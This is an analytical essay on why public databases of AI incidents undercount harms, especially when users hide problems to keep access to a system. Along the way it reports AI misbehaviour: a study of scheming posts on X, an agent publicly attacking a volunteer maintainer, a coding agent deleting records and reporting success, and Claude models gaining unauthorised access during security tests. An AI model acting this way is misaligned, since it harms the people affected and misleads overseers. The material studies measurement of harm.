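# Selection bias in public evidence of AI harms when users have reasons to conceal

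## How an AI harm enters the public record

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases people can study differ systematically from the cases that happened. Evidence about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is prone to this error because no one keeps a full list of the occasions on which a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a coding tool destroyed a firm's files or a face-recognition system led police to arrest the wrong person. Outsiders rely on a public record made up of news stories, court filings, users' posts, company disclosures, and the databases that volunteers and international bodies build from these sources. An event enters that record only if someone notices it and makes it known. Some people who notice have reasons to stay silent, including users who fear losing access to the system if they report the event.

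How much this silence distorts the public evidence depends on how harms come to be recorded in the databases that researchers and regulators consult.

### Why a count is not a rate

An *incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm to people, property or the environment. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a driverless car running a red light at an empty crossing. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, measured, for example, in users, conversations or miles driven. The *base rate* is the true number of harms divided by exposure, and it is what most people want to know when they ask how dangerous a system is. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a harm, once it has occurred, reaches the public record.

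Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes these quantities together. Ignoring false and duplicate entries, the relation is a simple product:

incidents on record = exposure × base rate × reporting probability

Some invented figures for a single chatbot show how badly the left-hand side can mislead.

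| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 300 million |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 8% |
| Incidents on record | 50 | 120 |

The count of recorded incidents more than doubles even though the risk per conversation halves. Dividing by the number of conversations corrects only part of the error. The recorded rate falls by a fifth, from 1 incident in 2 million conversations to 1 in 2.5 million, while the true rate falls by half. The recorded rate is also too low, by a factor of 20 in the first year and 12.5 in the second. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the reporting probability had dropped to 2% in the second year, the record would show 30 incidents, and a reader would see improvement even though the number of people harmed rose by half.

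Growth in reported AI incidents is very weak evidence about the base rate of harm, because media scrutiny and chatbot use have also grown. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME, Booth (2026) cites figures from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Reports grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025.

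### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The probability that a harm is reported is the product of the probabilities that it passes each filter in turn. To illustrate the filters, suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deletes a table of customer records at a small firm and then displays a message that the job succeeded.

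1. *Detection.* Somebody has to be able to see the harm. If nobody opens that table for six months, there is nothing to report yet.
2. *Attribution.* The developer has to recognise an AI failure, and not put the loss down to a colleague's slip or a bad backup.
3. *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. The developer may close the window without saving the session, or the log may expire.
4. *Disclosure.* The record has to reach someone who reports it, for instance because the developer posts a screenshot or talks to a journalist.
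5. *Capture.* A database has to pick the report up, through a volunteer who happens to read it or software that scans the news.
6. *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. An article on how coding agents keep deleting files, with no particular event in it, may not.

Each filter acts only on the cases that passed the earlier ones, so the pass rates multiply. If each of the six filters passes 70% of the cases that reach it, the reporting probability is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. At 50% each, it is 1.6%. One strict filter can lower the probability as much as several looser ones. If disclosure passes 10% of cases and the other five filters pass 70% each, fewer than 2 harms in 100 reach the database. These pass rates are illustrative, but they show how a database can miss most harms even when no single filter removes most of the cases that reach it.

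The funnel also shows where a user can hide something. The developer in the example can keep quiet, which stops the case at disclosure. They can also delete the session, which stops it at recording, or tell the boss that they dropped the table themselves, which stops it at attribution. In either of those cases, nobody at a later stage would know there had been anything to disclose.

The filters do not remove cases at random, so the record is unrepresentative as well as too small. Mengesha and colleagues expect high inclusion for acute, dramatic and plainly AI-related harms to vocal, well-resourced victims who speak English, and for events in regulated sectors, such as a fatal crash of a driverless car that a regulator investigates. They expect low inclusion for a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant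 can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

### How the two main databases work

The last two filters depend on how people built the databases, and the two best-known ones differ a good deal.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020, inspired by the shared accident records that helped make commercial flying safer. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, usually a news article and sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Human editors review the submissions and group those about the same event under one incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID held 1,460 incidents around May 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934.

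Even among the named contributors, a few people do much of the work. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former editors, one of whom described looking for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database's correspondence that most contributors do not search systematically. They send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some also use keyword alerts. The data therefore partly reflect what a few dozen people happen to read and care about. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings,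 and suspected that the interests of a small team of editors might partly explain the cluster.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) in 2023, which automates the same work. A commercial service called Event Registry monitors news outlets worldwide and groups articles into events (Ledford 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is broader than a near miss. On the date of the AIID figures above, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

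The totals don't show that AIM covers six times as much harm, because the two databases define and count incidents differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AIID counts a "near harm" as an incident and files harms that have yet to occur separately, as "issues". The way AIM groups articles into events matters more. Its software processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so articles that appear further apart may be recorded as separate events. Coverage of a serious harm usually lasts longer than that, with a first report, perhaps a lawsuit months later, and then a feature on the trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 that linked chatbots to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases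 remained.

Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That seems right, but a lower bound is not much help for comparing two systems or two years, since the gap between the bound and the true number can differ from one to the other.

### Who makes harms known

Disclosure depends on people. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) examined who disclosed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the crowdsourced AIAAIC repository. Two researchers read every report and coded several details, including who had first revealed the incident to the public.

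Outside investigators helped bring to light 108 of the 202 cases (53%), including the media (49 cases), police, courts and regulators (46), and researchers and fact-checkers (22). Victims and members of the public accounted for 76 cases (38%). Organisations close to the technology disclosed 13 (about 6%). Of these, companies that develop AI disclosed only 6 (3% of all cases), organisations that had adopted an AI system disclosed 4, and holders of large datasets disclosed 3. Whistleblowers inside the responsible organisations accounted for 3 cases and friendly hackers for 2. In 14 cases the reports did not identify a source. The categories overlap because more than one party can bring the same case to light.

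These shares cover only incidents that became public, so they don't measure how many failures developers knew about and kept to themselves. A low share for companies could mean that they know little or that they disclose little. The AIID's records suggest the latter. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, hoping for the kind of detail that companies share after a security breach. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues judged that 97% of these did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Only five were official statements that a responsible company had made on its own initiative, such as the blog post Microsoft published after its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages in 2016.

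The 38% for victims and the public covers users of a system, people harmed by someone else's use of it, and bystanders who came across the results, so it cannot be read as the share that users contribute. The largest type of incident in the sample, at 78 cases, was fake or non-consensual imagery and impersonation, where the person harmed often never used the tool. Someone who finds a faked nude picture of themselves online, for example, does not risk losing access to a tool by reporting it. The users whose silence would matter most here, those who value a system and have seen it go wrong, are an unknown part of the 38%.

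### What the databases miss

Several studies have searched these collections for a particular kind of harm and found little. Ledford looked for harms at work. The AIID had no filter for workers, so he downloaded all 721 incidents it held in August 2024, searched the articles for words such as "firing", "scheduling" and "worker death", and read the results by hand, which left 57 incidents. AIM has a label for workers, which returned 600 incidents for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, but the label covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and the engineers who build it. The worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, at a time when Hollywood strikes over AI were in the news, and 70% of those in that sector concerned future threats. Ledford worries that relying on news over-represents such sectors, regardless of how exposed workers elsewhere are.

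Incident databases also need distinct events to record, which makes some harms, including those at work, difficult to enter. Paeth and colleagues, writing as editors of the AIID, describe this difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Some families lost their children to foster care. The editors could not say exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use or when the harm ended, and it was unclear whether to record one incident or one for each family. Harms from recommendation algorithms are even harder to record, because an effect spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one of them. Tools built on the AIID have the same limitation. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a severity scale that a language model applies to each AIID entry, rates each incident separately and so leaves out harms that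 accumulate across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

Children's own accounts are also missing from the 1,331 incidents involving minors that Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Every account came from a third party: a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79, and desensitisation, which had its own category in the codebook, for none. Jiao, Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that dependence on chatbots is rarer than sexualised imagery. Dependence develops in private and seldom produces an event that a journalist can report or a court can consider, whereas faked pictures passed around a school do.

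The databases are therefore a better guide to what the press noticed than to what happened. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly describes its results in terms of coverage, sorting AIM's material into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share. A theme's share may fall because the harms have become less common or because the press has lost interest in them. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

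### Searching users' own posts

If news coverage limits which harms enter the public record, researchers can instead collect what users themselves publish. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this on the social network X for one class of behaviour, scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its users or developers did not intend and hides this. They also counted behaviour that showed only one of these elements, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

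The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting deceit, disobedience or alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation, so that the collection would contain transcripts and not just complaints. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 this produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep posts when in doubt, cut them to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and screenshots and scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

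Most of the evidence is moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score and one reached 8. In that incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer in charge by name after he rejected it. To check the model's scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is reassuring, but 52 posts is a small sample of the many the pipeline handled, and the check doesn't rule out faked screenshots.

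The AIID had captured only a small fraction of these incidents, even though users had already made them public.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints about AI does not explain the growth. The growth also does not show that AI systems became five times as prone to scheming, because companies released several new agents during those months, people gave them more to do, and users may have become more alert to this behaviour or more practised at documenting it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all of these possibilities. To separate them, they would need to know in how many interactions a system could have schemed but did not, which they cannot learn from posts on X.

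The method is still subject to the earlier filters, because a user has to notice the behaviour, blame the AI, keep the transcript and choose to post it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think substantial under-reporting is likely even on X, whose users lean towards technology professionals and enthusiasts. They say that many people who see something odd will not bother to post, that developers inside companies may be bound by confidentiality, and that less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but that no one can determine by how much without the AI developers' internal monitoring data. They do not list wanting to keep using the system as a reason for silence.

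## Why users hide what a system does in order to keep it

*Concealment to keep access* means withholding or disguising what a system did because the user might lose the system, or see it changed, if they disclosed it. Mengesha and colleagues count disclosure incentives in general among the biases that act along their funnel, and the wish to keep access is one such incentive.

Suppose a woman talks every evening to a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner, and one night it urges her to stop taking her medication. She is alarmed and ignores the advice, but she tells nobody. She may fear that the company will decide she provoked the reply and close her account, which would be a *personal loss*. She may also fear that the company will retrain the chatbot, so that every user loses the character they know, which would be a *shared loss*. If the company promised never to close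 an account over a report, that would remove only her first fear, because retraining would still change the chatbot for her and everyone else.

### Silence with other causes

Much of the silence about AI failures is unrelated to users' interest in keeping access to a system. Some users have noticed nothing wrong, so they have nothing to conceal. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which most users of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, remembered a good experience with it, and most remembered no bad one. Some of those who remembered no bad experience had nothing to report, and others will have missed a false or biased answer.

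Others see what happened and don't regard it as harm. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people's relationships with chatbots, describes a user who gave her chatbot the benefit of the doubt because she blamed the harm on programming it couldn't control. Some users give high ratings to conversations that researchers class as harmful. Unlike users who conceal, these users might describe what happened freely if asked. *Digital Companionship* also describes users who felt obliged to protect their companion's memories and continuity. Hiding a fault for the chatbot's sake is a borderline case of hiding it to keep the chatbot, though most people who do so probably want to keep it for themselves too.

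Some users also stay silent for practical reasons. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes collecting users' reports to evaluate AI systems already in use, warns that people may find a reporting tool too burdensome or not know that it exists. A better form or a visible button would help these users, but it would do little for someone who fears the consequences of reporting.

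Shame is harder to separate from the wish to keep access, because it also makes people hide a system they want to keep. About a third of the users in *Digital Companionship* reported bad consequences, including shame. A 32-year-old man hid his relationship with the companion app Replika from family and friends because he expected them to think he was crazy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely on such apps, found users who worried that others would judge their character by that reliance. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One had posted a screenshot of a chat, deleted it within two hours because of harassment, and had also received death threats.

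People who are embarrassed about a relationship with a chatbot hide it from relatives and strangers, and would do so even if the chatbot had never done anything wrong. They could report a fault without embarrassment if the company offered a confidential channel. But users who fear a restriction have the most reason to hide a fault from the company, because the company could impose the restriction.

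A user may also stay silent to hide their own misuse, such as tricking a chatbot into producing material that its provider forbids. The system's behaviour is then incidental to what the user wants to conceal. But users who did nothing wrong may also be accused of misuse when they report a problem. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said they got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that they had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. Another said that the lead developer of a companion app told people who raised problems that they must have prompted the behaviour, and that the developers deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Eom and colleagues did not try to verify these accounts, but a user who believes them will expect a report of harm to lead to an accusation, and so will see a higher chance of personal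 loss.

Employers' confidentiality rules silence some people who would gladly talk, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues noted of developers. These developers fear losing their jobs, whatever the AI provider might do. But the employer itself may be trying to keep the system, since a firm that depends on a coding agent may forbid its staff to discuss failures so that the provider doesn't restrict the agent.

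### The choice as an inequality

A user who has noticed a harm compares what a report would bring them with what it might cost. They report when

B > E + pV + sV

*B* is the user's benefit from reporting, including the satisfaction of warning others and the chance of a repair. *E* is the effort of reporting, plus any other burden unrelated to access, such as embarrassment. *V* is the value of access to the user. *p* is the chance that the user loses their own access because of the report, so *pV* is the expected personal loss. *s* is how much this one report raises the chance that everybody loses the system as it is, so *sV* is the expected shared loss. Adding *pV* and *sV* slightly overcounts the loss, since nobody can lose the same access twice, but this hardly matters while *p* and *s* are small. If the user expects a restriction to remove only half of what they value, the expected shared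 loss is *sV*/2.

The inequality can be used to test whether a user's silence meets the definition. Silence counts as concealment to keep access when *B* is greater than *E* but no greater than the whole right-hand side, because the user would have reported if access had been safe. If *B* is below *E*, the user would have stayed silent anyway. The test overlooks people who have two reasons for silence, each sufficient on its own. A man who is too ashamed to report and also afraid of losing his account will stay silent even if either reason disappears.

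Suppose the woman with the companion chatbot values making a report at $50, the effort it takes at $10, and the access she would risk at $2,000. She stays silent once *p* and *s* together reach 2%.

| What she would report | p | s | Total cost | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull fault, under her own name | 0.1% | 0.001% | $12.02 | Yes |
| A conversation that looks like misuse, under her own name | 3% | 0.001% | $70.02 | No |
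| The same conversation, anonymously | 0 | 0.001% | $10.02 | Yes |
| A shocking conversation, anonymously | 0 | 5% | $110.00 | No |

Anonymity removes the personal loss, which changes her decision about the conversation that looks like misuse but not about the shocking one. A shocking conversation would probably also raise the benefit of reporting, and she would report it if warning others were worth $150 to her.

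She has to estimate both chances herself, with little evidence. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt among users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, over advertisements, usage limits, stricter filters and the loss of models they liked. The article attributes such changes partly to the cost of running AI and partly to regulation that followed accusations of harm. A user who loses a favourite model can't tell how much other people's complaints contributed. If she overestimates their effect, she will keep quiet for no good reason.

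Some users want the system to change. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews of Replika and found users complaining openly about the chatbot's behaviour. One begged the company to remove its "creepy and inappropriate lines". Some had wanted a platonic friend or a therapist, and they complained in order to get the chatbot restricted, so the change would have been a gain for them. Fondness for a system therefore doesn't keep users silent by itself, but it does when they expect the company to spoil what they like while removing what went wrong.

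### Can one report change a product?

One objection to the idea of shared loss is that popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and one more complaint rarely changes anything. If a report raises the chance of a restriction by 1 in 100,000, the woman's expected shared loss is 2 cents. She would stay silent because of shared loss alone only if she valued access at $4 million or more.

The early history of Microsoft's Bing Chat supports the objection. Microsoft launched the chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, as part of its search engine in February 2023. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney had rattled users months earlier, but their experiences did not prevent the launch.

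Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* reports that users began posting screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot almost immediately after its launch, including replies in which it claimed to be a living thing with feelings and hinted at plans for world domination. News stories described its attempt to break up a journalist's marriage. Before the month ended, Microsoft had limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 replies a day, according to Tangermann's *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft looked for a way to curb the chatbot because of the reports of its odd behaviour.

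Some users felt the restrictions as a loss. An editor at New Scientist complained that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless", and people on Reddit pleaded with Sydney for a sign that it was still there. One Reddit user wrote that "of course" Microsoft had lobotomised it after the bad press. That user believed publicity had led to the loss, and users need that belief to have a reason to hide what a system does in order to keep it. Complaints from users could also help ease restrictions. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* reports that Microsoft soon moved to loosen the limits after user feedback.

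Bing Chat shows how disclosure can lead to a restriction within weeks. It is not a case of concealment, because its users published what they saw, and none of these articles describes anyone who later held a transcript back. Users posted so many screenshots that most of them individually made little difference. The story about the journalist's marriage may have made a good deal of difference, and a user with a transcript as strange as that one could reasonably put *s* well above 1 in 100,000.

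Character.AI has changed its product after complaints from far fewer people. In December 2024 it released new safety features days after parents sued over the treatment of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024). In October 2025, with several such lawsuits pending, it announced a ban on open-ended chats for everyone under 18. Fortune (2025) described the ban in the context of those lawsuits and a series of news reports about characters modelled on dead children. The lawsuits don't prove why the company acted, and the people who sued were parents, who had no access of their own to lose. Still, a teenager who used the app and knew of a grave case had reason to think that publicity might end everyone's access.

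The objection therefore holds for most reports, because a user with a minor fault to report can ignore the risk that everyone will lose the system. It fails for the most alarming reports, such as a transcript that could lead the evening news, because one of those could be enough to cause that loss.

Other users can also discourage a report even when it would have no effect on the product. If a community shuns anyone who complains in public, the reporter suffers however small *s* is. The evidence for this is thinner. Dupré, in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, found self-described minors on Reddit blaming the ban on parents who had raised safety concerns, on the developers and on one another. One wrote that if other teenagers had "just interacted with AI normally", it would not have happened. This blame came after the ban and was directed at groups. Other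 users welcomed the ban, and one called the app a drug. In the interviews by Eom and colleagues, participants who described deleted posts and blocked accounts attributed these to developers, and people hostile to AI companions harassed the user who posted a screenshot. It is plausible that users retaliate against a particular person who reports a harm, but these sources don't document it.

One post that Dupré quotes comes close to the situation in the definition. In it, a self-described minor wrote that Character.AI had stunted their learning and social skills, that they had spent 13 hours a day on it, and that they still felt they needed it. The post appeared after the company had announced the ban, so admitting the harm could do little to bring the ban about, and the expected shared loss was almost nothing. Nobody can know whether the minor would have written the same thing a month earlier.

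Users may also consider what other people would lose if a system were restricted. Suppose a million people value the companion chatbot as much as the woman does, and she gives each stranger's loss a thousandth of the weight of her own. A restriction would cost her the equivalent of another $2 million. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, her expected shared loss rises from 2 cents to about $20. At 1 in 20,000 it is about $100, which is enough to keep her from reporting. Concern for others also raises the benefit of reporting, since the same fault may endanger them. Her decision therefore depends on whether she thinks the chatbot helps people more than it harms them, and people who love a system usually think it does.

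### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and let only a limited number of companies test it. About two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement. The story came from one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that this person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating.

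*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story broke. To escape detection, the group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and tried tasks such as building simple websites, according to the website Attack of the Fanboy.

These people hid their own presence to keep access. Nothing in the reports suggests that they covered up any harm by the model, so the case belongs with the concealment of one's own misuse. It would have met the definition if the model had done something dangerous in front of them. Reporting that to Anthropic under their own names would have revealed their unauthorised access, which puts *p* close to 1, so they would have stayed silent unless reporting was worth more to them than access to the model.

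Their caution also limited what they could have seen. They avoided cybersecurity tasks, where Anthropic thought the model was most dangerous, and a group like this could use a system for weeks without learning much about its worst behaviour. Someone still talked to Bloomberg, which risked ending the whole group's access. Anonymity lowered that person's risk of reprisal but didn't protect the group from losing the model.

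### GPT-4o users and the safety router

Users of GPT-4o, a former ChatGPT model, left a much fuller record of how much users can value access. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after an outcry. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

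Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days around the first withdrawal. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of reliance on the model for work or other tasks in about 13%. Some users had named their chatbot and believed that it could not exist on another model. Lai argues that few users talked of moving to a rival service because what they valued was not available there, which left protest as their only option. *V* is high in the inequality because there is no substitute. OpenAI's reversal also gave these users evidence that their posts could change what the company did, and some may have concluded that damaging posts could do so too.

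In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some of their conversations to a different model partway through. OpenAI presented this safety router as a way to strengthen its safeguards, but many GPT-4o users resented it, and some changed what they told the chatbot. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected usable answers from 645 people in December, 421 of whom still used GPT-4o. Among these current users, 86% said that worry about routing made them feel they had to censor themselves, and 77% had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics. The survey also asked them whether they had avoided GPT-4o during a difficult moment because of routing. In response, 47% chose an answer about losing necessary support at a critical time, 33% had used it with hesitation, 11% had found alternatives, and 9% said that this had not happened to them. The #keep4o movement's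 *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) stated that disabled users often avoided the model during crises to escape the router's interventions. The survey supports this claim only loosely, because people who lost support when the router switched models may not have avoided GPT-4o beforehand.

These percentages can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, because the respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey under the #keep4o hashtag or in a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Duchesne and Xu belong to the campaign, which they disclose at the outset. The Decoder, reporting on the same backlash, noted that OpenAI's Reddit forum attracts highly engaged and technically skilled users, while most ChatGPT users never look into which model they are talking to.

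The self-censorship resembles concealment to keep access but does not quite meet the definition, because these users hid their own feelings and GPT-4o may have done nothing wrong. Their motive was still to keep access, since the software might otherwise have switched them to another model. The self-censorship also removes evidence, because a user who avoids a chatbot in a crisis leaves no record of how it would have responded.

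Duchesne and Xu told survey respondents that their answers would support advocacy, public education, policy discussions and legal analysis. This gave anyone who had been harmed by GPT-4o but still wanted to keep it good reason to leave the harm out entirely. In a follow-up survey of 110 people with disabilities or health conditions who used the model as an aid, 75% said that their human relationships had improved and one person said that they had worsened. The answers can't show whether the model helped nearly all of them or whether people it had harmed had given up on it before the survey or said nothing.

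In the follow-up, 94% of 108 respondents were willing to sign a waiver taking personal responsibility for their use in exchange for an end to routing. Signing away a possible claim against the company differs from hiding a harm, but users who do either are putting continued access ahead of any redress.

### Hidden use at work and in study

Employees hide that they draft reports with a chatbot their firm has banned, and students hide that a language model wrote the essays they submit. The system may have worked perfectly, in which case there is no misbehaviour to conceal. These users fear a reprimand or a failed course, so they hide their use from an employer or a teacher, who may have no contact with the AI provider.

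An employee who hides their use of a chatbot may also have to hide its errors. If the chatbot invents a sales figure and the employee sends it to a client, the employee cannot explain the error without admitting to using the chatbot. Whether this counts as concealment to keep access depends on what the employee fears. Someone who fears dismissal would speak up if the firm offered an amnesty for past use, but someone who fears that the firm will block the chatbot would not. If the whole department quietly relies on it, a colleague who reports an error threatens everyone's access.

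### Evaluators who depend on a laboratory

Outside organisations that test AI models for danger often need things only the developer can provide, such as an unreleased model or internal transcripts. For these evaluators, *V* is the ability to do their work, and a developer that dislikes a finding could refuse to cooperate next time.

Outside evaluators can depend on a system's developer for evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after it began assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and came across a set that the first scan had missed. Preparing for the outside review helped uncover an incident, but METR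 still relied on Anthropic for the transcripts.

Evaluators that depend on access can still report incidents. The same assessment mentions that the UK AI Security Institute had published an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A government institute may be harder to shut out than a small non-profit group, and legal protection for researchers could reduce that risk for both. Neither episode shows whether any evaluator has withheld a finding to preserve its access.

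### How common the motive is

No published study appears to have measured how many AI users stay silent because they want to keep a system. The motive is documented most clearly among the GPT-4o users who censored themselves and the group that tried not to attract attention on Mythos Preview, but in both cases people mainly hid things about themselves. There is even less direct testimony from people who saw a system do harm and said nothing in order to keep it.

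That scarcity is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare, because people who conceal something are unlikely to volunteer for a study of it. Eom and colleagues recruited 20 people from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, all of them willing to talk at length. Those who recognised harms had kept using their companions. One admitted to being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and another was always wary that the company might delete their companion or remove the platform. The interviews show that people can recognise a harm, value the system and fear losing it at the same time, but not how often people in that position keep quiet about the harm.

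Researchers could come closer with a survey that asks users who remember a harm whether they told anyone and, if not, whether they feared for their own account or for the system as a whole. The survey would need a large sample, since most users recall no bad experience. It would also need to protect respondents well enough that they would admit what they hid from the company. Researchers have already faced this difficulty with pilots and drivers who hide symptoms to keep their licences.

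## How concealment distorts estimates of risk

We can work out how users who hide a harm to keep a system would distort estimates of risk, even without knowing how many do so. The starting point is again the identity reports = exposure × base rate × reporting probability.

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users and harms 2 in every 1,000 of them. If 1% of the people it harms report it, the public sees 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20 reports. The public would also see 20 reports if the chatbot had harmed 400 people and 5% of them reported it, or 5,000 people and 0.4% of them did. An analyst who knows the number of users and the number of reports therefore still can't calculate the rate of harm without knowing what share of harmed people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a similar result for problems that residents report.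 An analyst can't determine how readily people report problems from a count of distinct problems alone, unless the analyst already knows how often problems arise and how long they last.

### Missing for a reason

Missing reports distort estimates of risk less when they are missing by chance. Suppose a firm loses a random half of the complaints it receives. The remaining half contains roughly the same mix of complaints, and a manager who knows that half are missing can double the count. If a clerk instead shreds the complaints most likely to lead to a lawsuit, the remaining ones look mild, and the manager can't tell from them how many serious ones there were.

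Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after adjusting for everything observed. An income survey has this problem if rich people refuse to answer because they are rich.

Concealment to keep access also biases estimates of risk, because users have the most to lose by reporting when they value the system or when the event is alarming enough to bring a restriction. Whether a report exists therefore depends on how good the system is and how serious the harm was, which are the things an analyst wants to learn about. Gathering more reports of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias.

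### Comparing two systems

In this invented comparison, users prize system A and are fairly indifferent to system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harms per 1,000 users | 2 | 1 |
| Harms that occur | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 50 |

System B causes harm at half the rate of system A, but public reports make it look 2.5 times as dangerous. Adjusting for exposure doesn't correct the error, because both systems have the same number of users. The reports would rank the two correctly only if B's users were less than twice as likely as A's to report a harm.

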